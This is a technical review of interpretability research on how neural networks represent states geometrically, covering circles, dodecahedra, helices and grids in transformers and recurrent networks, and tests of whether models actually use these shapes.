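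Circles of this kind first attracted attention in modular addition. In 2023, Nanda and others found that a small transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113 places the numbers on several circles, each with its own frequency. It then combines sines and cosines so that the score of a candidate answer $c$ for $a+b$ is a sum of terms like $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which all peak at the right answer. One circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones, because at the lowest frequency the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998 of the maximum. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so their sum is clearly highest at the right one. In the same year, Zhong and others found that some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

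These networks add only two numbers, but a running product can have a hundred factors. The number of layers in a transformer limits how it can combine them.

### Shortcuts for long products

Mozer and colleagues point out that a transformer that computed each state from the previous one would need a deeper layer for every update. A hundred updates would therefore take about a hundred layers.

For some groups, there is a shortcut whose depth does not grow with the length of the sequence. Consider a triangle that each instruction may rotate by thirds of a turn and then flip over. Once the triangle has been flipped, later rotations turn it the other way. If $f_t$ counts the flips and $k_t$ the thirds of a turn, and instruction $t$ contributes $b_t$ flips and $a_t$ thirds, then

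$$f_t = f_{t-1}+b_t \pmod 2, \qquad k_t = k_{t-1}+(-1)^{f_{t-1}}a_t \pmod 3 .$$

A model can first count the flips so far at every token, which is an ordinary sum. This gives it the sign of every rotation, so the total rotation is a second sum. Attention can compute each sum at all tokens in parallel. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves a more general version of this idea. Its construction uses one block of layers for each simpler part of a process, and an MLP between blocks looks up the next part's inputs from the results so far.

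The rearrangements of five objects can't be broken down into sums in this way. According to Li and colleagues, many other state-tracking tasks, including simulating finite automata, can be converted into tracking these rearrangements. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for sequences of every length.

A slower shortcut works for every group, because a product doesn't depend on how one groups its factors:

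$$x_1x_2x_3x_4 = (x_1x_2)(x_3x_4).$$

The first layer can multiply neighbouring pairs of changes, the second can multiply the resulting products in pairs, and so on. After layer $l$, each token holds the product of the last $2^l$ changes, so seven layers are enough for a hundred changes. In 2023, Liu and others used this type of construction to show that transformers can simulate finite automata with a depth that grows only logarithmically with input length.

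Li and colleagues trained and fine-tuned language models on rearrangements and found that the models consistently learned one of two methods, with chance largely determining which. The first is the pairwise method above. The second begins with parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Parity is a sum modulo 2, so a few layers can compute it and rule out half of the possible states. The model then uses a pairwise method to find the correct state among those that remain. In these models, the second method was less reliable than the first on long sequences. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model simulated the changes one by one.

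The method a model uses to track state affects where researchers should look for a geometric figure. In the pairwise method, the middle layers hold products of recent changes, most of which aren't yet the current state. In a sequence of 100 changes, a probe applied after the third layer should recover the current state only at the first eight tokens. Activations at later tokens might still lie on the same figure, each at the point for the product of the last eight changes.

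### The right class but not the right state

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found that transformers often learn only part of the state. They trained small models, most with four layers, on sequences of 100 random changes and asked for the running product at every token. From the 17th token on, a model trained on $A_4$, the group of the twelve even rearrangements of four objects, gave the exact state only 24.98% of the time. But the twelve states fall into three classes of four, and the model's answer was in the right class 99.96% of the time.

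The classes come from ignoring the order of the changes. Start with ABCD, and let one change cycle the first three objects to give CABD. Let another cycle the last three, so that it turns ABCD into ADBC. Applying the first and then the second gives CDAB, while the reverse order gives BADC. Both results belong to the class

$$\{\text{ABCD},\ \text{BADC},\ \text{CDAB},\ \text{DCBA}\}.$$

In $A_4$, reordering the changes never changes the product's class. One can number the three classes 0, 1 and 2 so that applying two changes in succession adds their numbers modulo 3. Tracking the class therefore only requires a running sum modulo 3. Zhang and Li call such a set of states a quotient class.

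If the model identifies the class 99.96% of the time but has no information about which of its four members is correct, its accuracy should be $0.9996/4 = 24.99\%$. The measured accuracy is 24.98%. The model's probabilities for the four members are also almost equal. On average they differ from a uniform distribution by 0.0002 bits, compared with 2 bits if the model were certain of one member.

The same rule applies to other groups. The last column of the table gives the share of exact answers among those in the right class.

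| Group | States | Classes | States per class | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetries of a square | 8 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 49.95–50.05% |
| Orders of three objects | 6 | 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.32–33.39% |
| Even orders of four objects ($A_4$) | 12 | 3 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
| $\mathrm{SL}(2,3)$, a group of matrices | 24 | 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| Orders of four objects ($S_4$) | 24 | 2 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
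| Orders of five objects ($S_5$) | 120 | 2 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

$A_4$ and $\mathrm{SL}(2,3)$ both have three classes but different accuracies, so accuracy depends on the size of the classes, not their number. For $S_4$ and $S_5$, the two classes are the even and odd rearrangements. Every rearrangement in $A_4$ is even, so parity can't distinguish between them, and the result is more general than the parity method of Li and colleagues. When the order of the operations makes no difference, each class has one member. This is true of a counter modulo 8, which the same type of transformer tracked with 99.26% accuracy.

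Zhang and Li also prove that no model that ignores order can do much better on long sequences. If each class has $f$ members and the $t$ changes are uniformly random, the best possible accuracy exceeds $1/f$ by at most

$$\Big(1-\frac1f\Big)\sqrt{\frac{t+3}{2^{t+1}}} .$$

For $A_4$ this is 0.7 percentage points after 17 changes and almost zero after 40. The trained models do seem to ignore order on long sequences, since shuffling the earlier changes hardly affects their predictions, but they track short sequences exactly. A four-layer model trained on $S_4$ for five million updates tracked about nine changes, while a pairwise method with four layers could track 16.

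The models that fail on $A_4$ are, in principle, deep enough to track it. As with the triangle, this can be done with two sums, one for the class and another for the member. The models compute only the first. In a different setup, a model trained on $S_4$ got one step further and distinguished six classes of four elements, but this kind of intermediate result appeared in only five of 21 runs.

One possible reason is that examples of the same class with different members push the model's weights in directions that nearly cancel. At the 40th token, their combined push was only 0.8 to 3.3% as large as it would have been if they had all pushed in the same direction. But altering these training signals didn't help the models track longer sequences exactly, so the cause is still unclear.

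### The figures in transformers

In an appendix, Zhang and Li examine the shapes these classes form in 40 trained transformers. They average each class's activations after the last layer, at the 51st token. The three classes of $A_4$ lie near the corners of a triangle, and the eight states of the counter modulo 8 form an approximate octagon. One group has 25 classes, which behave like two separate counters modulo 5. The model stores them in two planes, each with five clusters.

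The triangle alone is weak evidence because any three points form one; only its near-regularity needs explaining. The octagon is more informative, since eight points could spread over seven dimensions but take up only two here. Thirty-eight of the 40 models used the smallest number of dimensions in which rotations and reflections can reproduce the group's action on the classes. These measurements come from the last step before the output, so they show how the model stores its answer but are weaker evidence of how it computes that answer.

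Exchanging this small part of the activation between two sequences changed the model's answer to the other sequence's class in 93 to 100% of cases in 39 of the 40 models. To test whether the model computes later classes from the stored one, Zhang and Li replaced the whole activation at the 51st token one layer earlier, where later tokens could still attend to it. At the next token, the median model's answer was consistent with the inserted class 0.9% of the time and with the original class 96.8% of the time.

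We would expect this if the model recomputed the sum at every token. The evidence isn't conclusive, because in some models the replacement often failed to change the answer even at the 51st token, and the state could also be spread over several tokens.

### The dodecahedron in recurrent networks

Zhang and Li trained two common types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, on $A_5$, the group of 60 even rearrangements of five objects. Unlike transformers, recurrent networks pass a hidden state from each token to the next. In $A_5$, knowing which rearrangements were applied but not their order gives almost no information about a long product. The transformers accordingly performed at chance on long sequences.

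The recurrent networks eventually tracked $A_5$ almost perfectly. Before that, all six went through a stage in which they were correct about a third of the time, because they tracked the positions of only two of the five objects. Each of the $5\times4=20$ possible pairs of positions leaves three even arrangements of the other objects, so a random guess among them is correct one time in three.

Knowing where A and B are is enough to work out where the next change will move them, so a network that updates its state one step at a time can use this partial record. The pairwise method can't, because joining two halves of a sequence requires knowing what the second half does to objects wherever the first half may have left A and B. The partial record for the second half only shows where it would move A and B from their original places. This may explain why Zhang and Li never found such partial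 records in standard transformers. When they added a feedback connection from the last layer to the first layer at the next token, a transformer trained on $S_4$ did go through a stage with a partial record, but only for one of three random seeds.

In four of the six recurrent networks, the average hidden states for the 20 classes lie in three dimensions, almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, although 20 points could span up to 19 dimensions. Each input rotates the dodecahedron approximately onto itself. For example, an input that moves all five objects in a cycle rotates it by 72 degrees.

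This is because a dodecahedron has exactly 60 rotations, which combine in the same way as the 60 members of $A_5$. Changes that leave A and B in place and cycle the other three objects correspond to rotations by a third of a turn about an axis through two opposite corners. If $w$ is one of these corners, three of the 60 rotations leave it in place, so the full set takes it to $60/3=20$ different places, the corners of the dodecahedron. $A_5$ can't act by rotations in fewer than three dimensions unless every member leaves everything fixed, so no code of this kind can use fewer dimensions.

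To test whether the networks use this code, Zhang and Li took a network's states after 50 changes in two different sequences and copied the three coordinates from one state into the other. They left the rest of the recipient state unchanged and continued with the recipient's inputs. If the coordinates hold the tracked places, the network should start from the donor's places and update them with the recipient's changes. Across all six networks, the predictions matched this 90.0 to 99.9% of the time over the next 50 tokens. When they instead copied everything except these coordinates, the network kept the recipient's places in 89.1 to 99.9% of cases.

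These figures include two LSTMs that needed seven dimensions instead of three. Their code combines a three-dimensional part with a four-dimensional part that mainly records the place of one object. Copying either part alone worked 16 to 21% of the time, but copying both worked more than 99% of the time.

There is therefore strong evidence that these networks carry a state forward on a regular figure, but the corresponding test in transformers mostly failed. The dodecahedron is also temporary, since it appears at a stage before the networks learn the full state.

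### Walks on graphs

A state can also be a position on a graph. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether a language model picks up the structure of a graph from its prompt. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words visited on a random walk. They averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and applied PCA. With a short prompt, the arrangement of these averages reflected the words' usual meanings, but as the prompt grew longer it came to resemble the grid.

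For words on a ring, Park and colleagues used pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. The vectors for "apple" and "orange", which were on opposite sides of the ring, were still close together in layer 6 but almost opposite in layer 26. When the words were the days of the week in scrambled order, the usual weekday circle remained in the first two components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

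Park and colleagues measured the fit between the layout and the map with the Dirichlet energy,

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at choosing a valid next word, which suggests that the layout helps with the prediction.

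A simpler process could produce the same picture. On a walk, each word follows one of its neighbours, and attention often copies information from recent tokens. Suppose the vectors of ten words on a ring start out unrelated, and attention adds to each the average of its two neighbours' vectors. The first two components then show the ring and account for 60% of the variance, although the model has only mixed adjacent words and has no map. Park and colleagues show that recalling a word's neighbours from one or two earlier occurrences can't explain how accuracy rises, but this doesn't establish that the model uses the layout to make its predictions. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tests models on the same kind of walk, requiring a valid next word either immediately or after several tokens of instructions, and concludes that they struggle to use what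 they have learned from the walk.

In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026) trained small transformers on 20-step walks that start at the centre of a grid and must end at a given position. The tokens are the moves (left, right, up and down), and the models receive at most eight of them as input. The current position $(x,y)$ and the number of steps taken $t$ are enough to predict the rest of the walk.

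Here the order of the moves doesn't affect the place, so a model can ignore it and still know the state exactly. After the first attention layer, the activations are close to a linear function of

$$\big(x/t,\ y/t,\ \log t\big).$$

The attention head weights all moves so far about equally. The vectors it copies for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down, so their average represents the average displacement per move. After the moves right, right, up and left, for example, the walker is at (1, 1), and the average is (0.25, 0.25). The head also averages a vector for each position in the sequence, and this average indicates $t$. The three coordinates explain 86 to 99% of the variance of the activations.

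The map shrinks as the walk goes on. The place (2, 0) has the coordinate 1 after two steps and 0.25 after eight. The representation therefore looks more like a stack of smaller and smaller grids, one for each number of steps, than a single grid.

Transformers trained with one endpoint, two endpoints or obstacles have very similar representations at this stage and diverge only after the MLP. The model also keeps more information than its next prediction requires. Brenner and colleagues placed obstacles so that three places allowed the same moves with equal probabilities, and the activations after attention still distinguished the places. Recurrent networks predicted the walks equally well but mixed the coordinates with other information. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't require this clean map, which seems to come from the way attention averages its inputs.

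### Whether a finite set of points is a manifold

The formal definition of a representation manifold is not very useful for finite sets. If the values are separate states with nothing between them, every map from values to activations is continuous, so any set of distinct points counts as a representation manifold of intrinsic dimension 0.

Like the days of the week, ten totals or 20 classes give little evidence about the gaps between the points. Placing an activation in a gap and following it through later updates could show whether the model uses the shape as a continuous curve. If it does, a small shift along the curve should change the value slightly, and later updates should preserve the difference. If the states are separate, updates should move the activation back to the nearest point.

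In the recurrent networks with the dodecahedron, deviations from the class averages shrank to 36–60% of their previous size at each step. This is evidence that the networks represent states as separate points rather than as a continuous sphere. But the estimate uses a single rate for all directions, so it could miss a direction in which deviations persist.

For finite groups, it is more useful to ask whether the inputs permute the points by rotations or reflections than whether the points form a manifold. Zhang and Li tested this for the dodecahedron by scrambling which point each input should lead to. The rotations left at most 0.2% of the squared distances unexplained with the true destinations, and at least 65% with the scrambled ones. It is more reasonable to call the walker's coordinates a manifold, because $x/t$ and $y/t$ take many intermediate values and nearby values represent similar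 average displacements. But walks of at most eight moves still give a finite set of points. Longer walks would fill in the gaps, but Brenner and colleagues did not test them.

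## Whether the model uses the shape

A model can store a count on a curve even if the curve makes no difference to its predictions. It helps to separate four claims about such a representation, from weakest to strongest:

- The variable is decodable, so a probe can read it off the activations.
- Its information is concentrated in a small subspace, so changing that subspace makes the variable much harder to read.
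- Behaviour depends on the subspace, so changing it also changes the model's predictions.
- Behaviour depends on the shape, so it matters how the points are arranged within the subspace.

Each claim can be true even if the next is false. For example, Sharma and colleagues could decode bracket depth from their small transformers, but removing it hardly affected the predictions.

Scrambling the points that represent the counts would damage predictions whatever shape the points formed, because the weights of later layers are fitted to each count's usual position. The damage therefore wouldn't show that the model uses the shape. A better test is whether a simpler arrangement in the same order, such as a straight line, would work as well.

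The probe results in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the open models show only that the count can be decoded. Bassi and Tomar add evidence that information about brackets, tables, indentation and magnitude is concentrated in a few directions. Swapping three directions between tokens made their probes much less accurate, but they did not test the effect on the models' predictions.

### Removing and replacing the count

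Gurnee and colleagues tested the predictions in Haiku. At one early layer, they set the activations to zero along the main principal components of the per-count means. They then measured the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The loss rose substantially only where that token was a newline.

Todd and colleagues removed the top three components at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, which raised the average line-break error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect, but this is a weak control. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so three random directions contain on average only 0.07% of a vector's squared length. The contrast between newlines and other tokens in Haiku is more convincing because the removal is the same in both cases.

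Principal components can also contain information about other variables. Gurnee and colleagues think this matters less here because the count is active at most tokens, which leaves other features less room to share its subspace. Zeroing also moves the activation to a point that no count normally occupies, which could cause some of the damage. Todd and colleagues got similar results when they inserted the average instead of zero, but the average of the points on a curve usually lies off the curve too.

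Replacing one count with another avoids this problem. At the end of the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the mean activation for the true count of 42 and added the mean for another count $c$:

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c .$$

They did this in three adjacent early layers. They also changed the preceding token, "also", to a count six characters lower, so the two tokens stayed consistent. "Aluminum" needs ten characters, so it fits on the 50-character line at counts up to 40. Changing the count affected whether Haiku predicted a newline, even when they limited the replacement to the six-dimensional count subspace. Removal and replacement gave similar results in the two-dimensional subspace for the characters remaining.

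This is strong evidence that Haiku's behaviour depends on these subspaces, much like the evidence from state swaps in recurrent networks. But it doesn't show whether the model uses the shape, because replacing one mean with another would work just as well if the 150 means were scattered in no order through the six dimensions.

### When patching misleads

Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing a subspace can alter the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a small network stores an input $x$ in three hidden units as $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first also holds $x$ but is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second would affect the output strongly but is always zero, so it is dormant.

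Now suppose a researcher tries to change $x$ from 0 to 1 by patching only the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden units for the two inputs differ by $(1,0,1)$, and the part of this difference along $v$ is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. Adding it raises the output by 1, just as changing $x$ would, but leaves the third unit unchanged. The patch uses the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit. Patching either of these units alone would not change the output.

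Makelov and colleagues found this effect in a language model, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reviews their results. Patching one direction in an MLP reduced the difference between two answers' scores by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. Patching the whole activation is a useful check because it leaves dormant directions unchanged. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the check compares only the sizes of the effects. In the three-unit network the sizes are equal, so the check would miss the problem.

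The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect on the output. Principal components of per-value means are safer, since each one is a weighted sum of differences between means and can't include a direction in which the means don't differ. In the example, the only principal component is $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$. It has no dormant part, and patching along it changes the output through the third unit, as it does when the network runs normally. But it also includes the unused first unit, so PCA can still find dimensions that later layers don't use.

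### Distracting the counting heads

Gurnee and colleagues also changed Haiku's behaviour by editing the text rather than the activations. They first looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to the string "@@". In git diffs, which list changes to source code, this string is a delimiter, and it can make sense to start counting from a point other than the newline.

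They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths. The heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the insertion disrupted the prediction of a newline. To see whether any odd insertion would do this, they tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most lowered the newline's probability moderately but usually left it as the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these looked like code or delimiters. Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to affect the prediction more.

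The string also misled Haiku when the model was explicitly prompted to compare the lengths of two texts. Haiku seemed to measure only the part of a text after "@@", and chose the other text as shorter if it was shorter than that part. This fits well with a count that restarts at "@@".

The researchers predicted the effect from their account of the heads, so it is good evidence that the heads matter for line breaks. The 180 insertions are weaker evidence, because a code-like string could lower the newline's probability without any miscounting, by making the text look like source code, where different line-break rules apply. Restoring the heads' original attention while leaving the string in place would separate these explanations. Neither result is evidence about whether the count's representation has to be curved.

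### How the count becomes important in training

Chaudhari (2026), in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, tracked the count subspace of a small transformer as it learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width. An ordered curve of character counts formed rapidly, in a phase change, and the model began to predict line breaks accurately at the same time. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training. As the curve formed and approached its final shape, removing the subspace raised the loss more and more and made newlines less likely.

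The lack of an early effect is unsurprising, because the model can't yet predict line breaks at that stage. The gradual increase afterwards is more informative, because it shows that the subspace becomes more important as the curve forms. But the model's count probably also becomes more precise as the curve forms, so the increase doesn't show whether the precision or the shape is responsible. The task is also simpler than Haiku's, because the line width is fixed. The model only needs to know when the count approaches one value, and a single direction could provide that.

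Chaudhari describes the phase change as an escape from a saddle, a region where the loss is almost flat but falls away in a few directions, like the top of a mountain pass. The attention weights changed in only a few directions during the transition, and the loss briefly curved downwards along one direction. Starting with smaller weights delayed the transition. A simple growth model has the same property. If a signal starts at size $\alpha$ and grows exponentially at rate $s$, it reaches size 1 after a time of

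$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{s},$$

so each tenfold reduction in $\alpha$ adds the same delay.

The loss can change suddenly even if each part of the model changes gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. The count curve could form this way too, since in Haiku it is a sum of several heads' outputs.

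### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the shape more directly by steering Llama 3.1 8B, moving its weekday activations either around the circle or straight across it. They also tested months, letters and ages. For each task, they averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 successive points between two answers, either along the curve or along a straight line.

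They also fitted a curve to the model's normal output distributions and measured how far the steered outputs were from it. The distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical.

| Task | Distance when steering along the curve | Distance when steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
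| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to normal than steering along a straight line. The jumps seen when cutting across the weekday circle also occurred in the other three tasks. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes got more probability than any single value.

What we can infer from the jumps depends on how the model scores the answers. Suppose each weekday has a vector of length 1, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the activation. Halfway along a straight line from Monday to Thursday, the scores are as follows.

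| Arrangement of the days | Monday and Thursday | Tuesday and Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Flat circle | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Five-dimensional Fourier loop | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Seven directions at right angles | 0.50 | 0 |

If the days lay on a flat circle, the straight line would still take the answer through Tuesday and Wednesday, though only weakly. The jumps therefore suggest that the days span more than two dimensions and that later layers respond to the extra dimensions. Seven unrelated directions would also produce the jumps, so they aren't evidence for a loop.

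The orderly progress along the curve isn't strong evidence for a loop either. The curve passes through the average activation for Tuesday, which should produce the answer "Tuesday" however the days are arranged. A useful control would replace the curve with straight lines from each day to the next. If the outputs stayed just as natural, the order of the points would matter but not the curvature between them.

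Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path through the model's normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, these activations matched the original curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, where the match was weakest, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. This is better evidence for the curve, because the search target came from the outputs. But they searched only within 32 of the dimensions used to fit the curve, which limited how far the search could stray. Layer 28 is also close to the end of this 32-layer model, so the results are more about how the model expresses an answer than how it computes one.

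The method also works in two dimensions. For words placed on a 5 × 5 grid, like those in the experiments of Park and colleagues, moving an activation across a fitted sheet moved the predictions up and down the grid with little sideways movement, or sideways with little vertical movement. This strengthens the case that the layout affects the predictions and is not just a by-product of mixing adjacent words.

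*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for predictions that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the distribution much wider by the time its mean reached 500. Steering through activations the model normally produces kept the standard deviation close to 100. The shape therefore matters for controlling a model, even if the model could have learned the task with a simpler one.

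### Training towards a helix

Todd and colleagues asked whether making a shape more regular would improve the model. They added a small set of trainable weights to layers 0 to 5 of Llama-3.1-8B and trained them with a loss that depends only on the count representation at layer 5. Three probes read off the coordinates, and the target for a count $v$ is a point on an ideal helix,

$$\big(\cos(2\pi v/T),\ \sin(2\pi v/T),\ v/T\big), \qquad T=155,$$

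which they rotate and scale to fit the model's own averages. The loss pulls the average for each count towards its target and aims to halve the scatter of single tokens around that average. It doesn't refer to the model's predictions at all.

This training reduced the average line-break error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary fine-tuning on the predictions reduced it to 4.6. With at least five earlier lines to learn from, the two methods differed by only about 0.4 characters. Improving the representation of the count can therefore improve behaviour substantially. Training with other targets shows how much of the improvement comes from the helix itself.

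| Training target | Line-break error (characters) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
| The model's own averages, moved further apart | 9.0 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| Circle without the third coordinate | 8.2 |
| The count as a single number | 7.9 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |

Training towards a single number achieves 90% of the improvement from training towards a helix. The single-number target doesn't straighten the curve, because it constrains one coordinate and leaves the others free. The result therefore shows that training the bends directly adds little, but not that Llama could do without them. Ordinary fine-tuning also suggests that training the bends adds little. It produced the lowest error but only raised the $R^2$ of the fit to an ideal helix from 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 after helix training.

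In a second task, the shape seems to matter more. The model answers questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. Earlier research found that Llama solves these by ordinary addition (here, 6 + 4 = 10), representing the numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Todd and colleagues trained the representations of the month and the offset towards ideal circles, using only questions with sums up to 24. Accuracy on all sums up to 96 rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training towards evenly spaced points on a line gave 60.5%, and training towards the model's own average representations, moved further apart, gave 61.9%.

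Three details weaken the case for circles. Training only the period of 2 already gives 63.0%, and its target has just two points for each variable, one for odd numbers and one for even. The 73.3% comes from the best of many settings. When Todd and colleagues instead chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, circle training and ordinary fine-tuning both reached 62.8% overall. The alternative targets also used settings that had worked best for the circles, which may partly explain their lower scores.

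### Why copying the sharper shape fails

If the sharper circles caused the improvement, copying them into the original model should reproduce it. Todd and colleagues copied the trained coordinates for the month and offset at layer 18, and accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%.

Most of the improvement was in other directions. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most gave 68.9%. These directions mainly carry the sum. Setting them to the average over all questions with the same sum still gave 60.5%, while the average over questions with the same offset gave 22.2%. Training the month and offset therefore also produced a cleaner sum, although the loss did not include it.

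Timing may explain this. The new weights for this task are in layer 4, so they can improve everything the model computes from there to layer 18. Earlier research places the computation of the sum at layer 18, so copying in a cleaner month and offset at that layer may be too late. Copying them in a few layers earlier would test this explanation.

In the line-break task, copying the helix coordinates from the helix-trained model worked no better than copying them from the fine-tuned one, with an error of 12.9 characters in both cases. The improvement in this task was spread over many more directions. Copying the 64 directions that differed most at layer 5 had no effect, and copying 1,024 recovered only about two thirds of the improvement. Some of this may come from a better representation of line width. In Haiku, newlines store the width largely outside the count's subspace. If Llama does the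 same, training could improve both the width and the count, while copying the helix would transfer only the count.

Helix training, which forces three coordinates onto a helix, evidently also affected abilities other than counting. Accuracy fell from 65.4% to 62.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 52.5% to 49.8% on the maths problems of GSM8K, while ordinary fine-tuning barely changed either score.

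In another experiment, removing the three probe directions that define the helix had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, although removing the top three principal components was very damaging. This makes the failure of copying less surprising, because if later layers make little use of the probe directions at these widths, making their values more accurate can't help much.

Both sets of directions contain the count, but only one of them matters. A two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation is $(z+n,\ n)$, where $z$ is the count and $n$ is unrelated noise with an average of zero. A probe can recover the count exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Removing that direction leaves $(\tfrac z2+n,\ \tfrac z2+n)$, which still contains the count at half strength. The per-count means are $(z,0)$, so their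 principal component is $(1,0)$, and removing it leaves $(0,n)$, which doesn't contain the count. Training a new probe after removing the helix directions would show whether this happens in Llama.

Removing the helix directions does more damage on lines longer than 150 characters. But the helix fits the longer counts poorly, and its $R^2$ in the original model falls from 0.69 to 0.18 over counts from 20 to 300. The directions therefore matter most where the counts no longer follow the helix. Similarly, the count's subspace in Gemma 3 4B affects line breaks most in the layers that have no spiral.
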